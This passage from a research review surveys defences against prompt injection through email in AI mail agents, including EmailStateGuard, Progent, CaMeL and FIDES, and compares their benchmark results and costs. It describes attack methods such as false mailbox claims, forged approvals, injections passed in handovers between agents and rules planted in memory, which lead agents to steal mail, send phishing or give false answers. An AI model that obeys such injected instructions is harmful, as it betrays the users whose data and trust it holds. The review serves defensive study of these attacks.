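When the detector for false mailbox claims rated an email as high risk, the software put a warning above the email and passed both to the agent. The 69.58% therefore reflects how often agents went ahead despite any warning, and a detector that removed the email might have done better. The result for the warning prompt is more discouraging. The prompt told the agent not to act on unverified claims about the mailbox, which nearly describes the attack, yet the attack still worked three times in five.

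Wu and colleagues built a prototype called EmailStateGuard. If an email claims that the mailbox is full, the guard checks this with the mail server over an authenticated connection. If the claim is false, the guard blocks the action. If it is true, the guard still checks that the tool, recipient and scope of the action fit the user's task, because a full mailbox doesn't justify sending its contents to a stranger.

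Wu and colleagues built the guard to defeat the attack they tested it on. The result shows that checking a factual claim with the mail server works better than asking a model whether the claim sounds true. It provides little evidence about emails that make no such claim, like Aim's message to Copilot or a forged approval from the user.

The paper reports no trial against attackers who knew about the guard. Such an attacker could make the claim true, for example by filling the mailbox with large messages, which would leave only the check on the user's task. The paper also doesn't report how many ordinary tasks the agents completed under each defence, which matters because a guard that refused every tool call would also score 0 out of 480.

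### Why Progent's results vary

Progent looks much better in other tests. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports 24 successful attacks in 629 AgentDojo cases, or 3.8%. *Kairos* (2026) reports attack success rates on workspace tasks of 10.8% and 3.3% with two different agent models, using GPT-4.1 for Progent's policies. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports no successful attacks with manually written policies, and the agent still completed 88.5% of workspace tasks under attack.

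The difference is probably due in part to the attacks, since AgentDojo mostly uses a stock template and Wu and colleagues tailored their emails to mail agents. It also matters who writes the policy, because someone writing rules for a benchmark can study its tasks, while a clerk's requests change every day.

Even a well-written policy can't always separate good actions from bad ones. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives an example from AgentDojo's workspace, where sometimes the user wants to email Lily White and at other times an attacker wants the agent to email her. A policy that checks the address, but not why the agent chose it, will either let the attack through or make legitimate tasks fail.

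### How CaMeL and FIDES track data

CaMeL and FIDES are meant to supply that missing information. Both draw on the two-model pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. One model plans the work and can call tools but doesn't read untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

Suppose the clerk asks an assistant to find a supplier's latest quote and send the price to a colleague. CaMeL's planning model receives only that request. It writes a short program that searches the mailbox, has the quarantined model extract the price, and sends it to the colleague. Instructions hidden in the quote can corrupt the price, but they can't add a step that forwards the mailbox to a stranger, because the planning model wrote the steps before the software opened any email. As the program runs, CaMeL also records where each value came from, so a policy can stop private data from going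 to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

Microsoft's FIDES keeps the usual loop in which the model chooses one action at a time, but it replaces untrusted text with a variable name (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). The planning model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing its contents.

Each piece of data has labels for whether it is trusted and who may read it. When the model combines $n$ pieces, the result is untrusted if any piece is, and its permitted readers are

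$$R = R_1 \cap R_2 \cap \dots \cap R_n$$

where $R_i$ is the set of people allowed to read piece $i$. If one email is between the clerk and her manager and another is between the clerk and a supplier, only the clerk may receive a summary of both. Ordinary code enforces the policy, so no wording in an email can talk it out of a refusal.

Some tasks require the planner to learn something from the email. If the user wants a calendar entry only when someone has asked for a meeting, FIDES can limit the quarantined model to answering yes or no. An answer chosen from $k$ options carries at most $\log_2 k$ bits, which is one bit for yes or no. An attacker might cause an unwanted meeting this way but couldn't pass the planner a new instruction. (Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their benchmark tests.)

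Neither design guarantees that the text itself is accurate. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the quarantined model write an empty summary, and the same weakness would let through a false password warning.

### What the tracking costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. These are their workspace results:

| Agent | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Successful injections |
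|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 62.8% | 33 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 43.4% | 0 |
| FIDES without policies | 63.5% | 56.1% | 1 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 64.0% | 0 |

Adding strict policies to an ordinary agent halved its usefulness, because reading almost any email made the agent untrusted. FIDES recovered more than half of that loss by hiding the email text in variables, but was still 16 points less useful than the undefended agent in ordinary use. Under attack, the two did about equally well, but most mailboxes are not under attack most of the time.

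FIDES could reduce task completion more on real mail, because Costa and colleagues tuned its instructions on workspace tasks. By their count, only 5% of those tasks require the agent to choose its actions based on what it reads. But GPT-4o is an old model. With OpenAI's o1, which is better at reasoning, FIDES without policies came within 6.3 points of the ordinary agent across all four environments.

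Estimates of CaMeL's task completion vary more. *SecureClaw* reports no successful attacks in 629 cases, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for Progent. *Agent-Sentry* reports a similar completion rate of 31.0% and finds CaMeL much slower than Progent. *Kairos* reports that, in the workspace, CaMeL completed 54.2% of tasks under attack with one agent model and 49.2% with another, and no attack succeeded.

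All three sources propose competing systems and had little incentive to make CaMeL perform well. Peters-Gill and colleagues had the opposite incentive, since Ilia Shumailov worked on both their study and CaMeL. They found that CaMeL needed a description of what each tool returns, because its planner has to write code to handle results it hasn't seen. With that added, CaMeL lowered scores by an average of 21.6 points across five models on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Those tasks don't involve mail, but the smaller loss for stronger models matches what Costa and colleagues saw with o1.

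Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested attacks on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, including separate workspace agents for email, calendar and files. CaMeL cut the ASR from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, but the researchers warn that this may reflect the benchmark's attacks more than the model's robustness.

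Every attack that still worked exploited a handover between agents. In these attacks, one agent put a stranger's text into its request to another agent, which treated the whole request as trusted. The proposed fix sends instructions and data through separate channels, and no attack succeeded against it in 949 cases per model.

### Closing the ways out

Microsoft's patches after EchoLeak and ReLeak closed particular outbound channels, and each new channel needed another patch. Nobody reported success rates before and after those patches, but Wu and colleagues' attacks on undefended agents give a rough idea of what closing every channel could achieve. Of the 353 successful attacks, 92 stole private mail, 81 sent phishing emails, 95 gave the user a false answer, and 85 cluttered the mailbox with unwanted drafts. Blocking the agent from sending anything out would have prevented the thefts and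 the phishing, but not the other 180 attacks. The ASR would still be 37.5%, though the worst of the harm would be gone.

### Figures from developers and a public contest

The developers' own figures are hard to compare. OpenAI's 50% attack success rate for Deep Research comes from a single email and one user request, while Anthropic's 23.6% for Claude in a browser is an average over many kinds of task. Google's 99.9% and Microsoft's new detection labels describe mail filters, not how often Gemini or Copilot follows malicious instructions in an email that gets through.

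An outside contest allows a more consistent comparison of models, although it covers more than mail. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition led by the security company Gray Swan AI. The 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models in 41 scenarios, including coding and operating a computer, and succeeded 8,648 times. The attack success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

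Those rates look far lower than the ones in Wu and colleagues' trials, where the attack emails succeeded 57.5% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 with no defence. But the models and the counting methods both differ. A contest average includes every failed draft of an attack, whereas Wu and colleagues sent emails built with a method that had already been worked out.

### Hardening the model or restricting the design

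OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all rely heavily on hardening their assistants through training, filtering or both. Google doesn't expect a permanent solution, so the case for hardening depends on making successful attacks rare enough that the convenience is worth the risk, as with spam.

Whether a 0.5% attack success rate is low enough depends on how often an attacker can try. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need 139 attempts for an even chance of at least one success at 0.5%, and 8 at 8.5%. Sending 139 emails costs almost nothing, although a filter might notice them. Even the best contest result isn't very reassuring for an agent that can read login codes and open web pages.

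The other side starts from Willison's "lethal trifecta" argument that one session should never combine outside mail, private data and an outbound channel, however well the model has been trained. Costa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for critical uses in business, banking and medicine, where they want guarantees that don't depend on a model's judgement. They work for Microsoft, which also sells the kind of filters that the first side favours.

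A developer would have to remove the assistant's access to private data, its exposure to outside messages or its ability to send data out. An assistant could answer questions about the whole mailbox but have no web access and display no links or images. An enquiries agent could reply to strangers but see only published information. An internal agent could read private files and send mail but never open a message from outside. The accounts clerk wants an agent that reads a supplier's query, looks up the invoice and replies, which requires all three capabilities.

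The restriction prevents data theft, but an email can still falsify a summary or get an agent to delete messages, since neither requires an outbound channel. A "session" must also include anything the assistant remembers from earlier conversations. ZombieAgent planted rules in one conversation that leaked data in later ones, so an assistant with memory can combine the three ingredients across conversations.

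Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian dispute a premise of both approaches, that instructions in data are the problem. Mail often contains information that should change what an agent does, such as an approval or notice that an authorization has expired, and an agent that ignored it would make different mistakes. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of CaMeL's failures on ordinary tasks to its committing to a plan before seeing the data.

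The strength of this objection depends on how much mail work a user can specify before anyone reads the mail. The workspace tasks in AgentDojo suggest that users can specify nearly all of it, but researchers wrote those tasks for a benchmark. A manager who forwards an email with the words "Can you handle this?" has specified almost none of the work.
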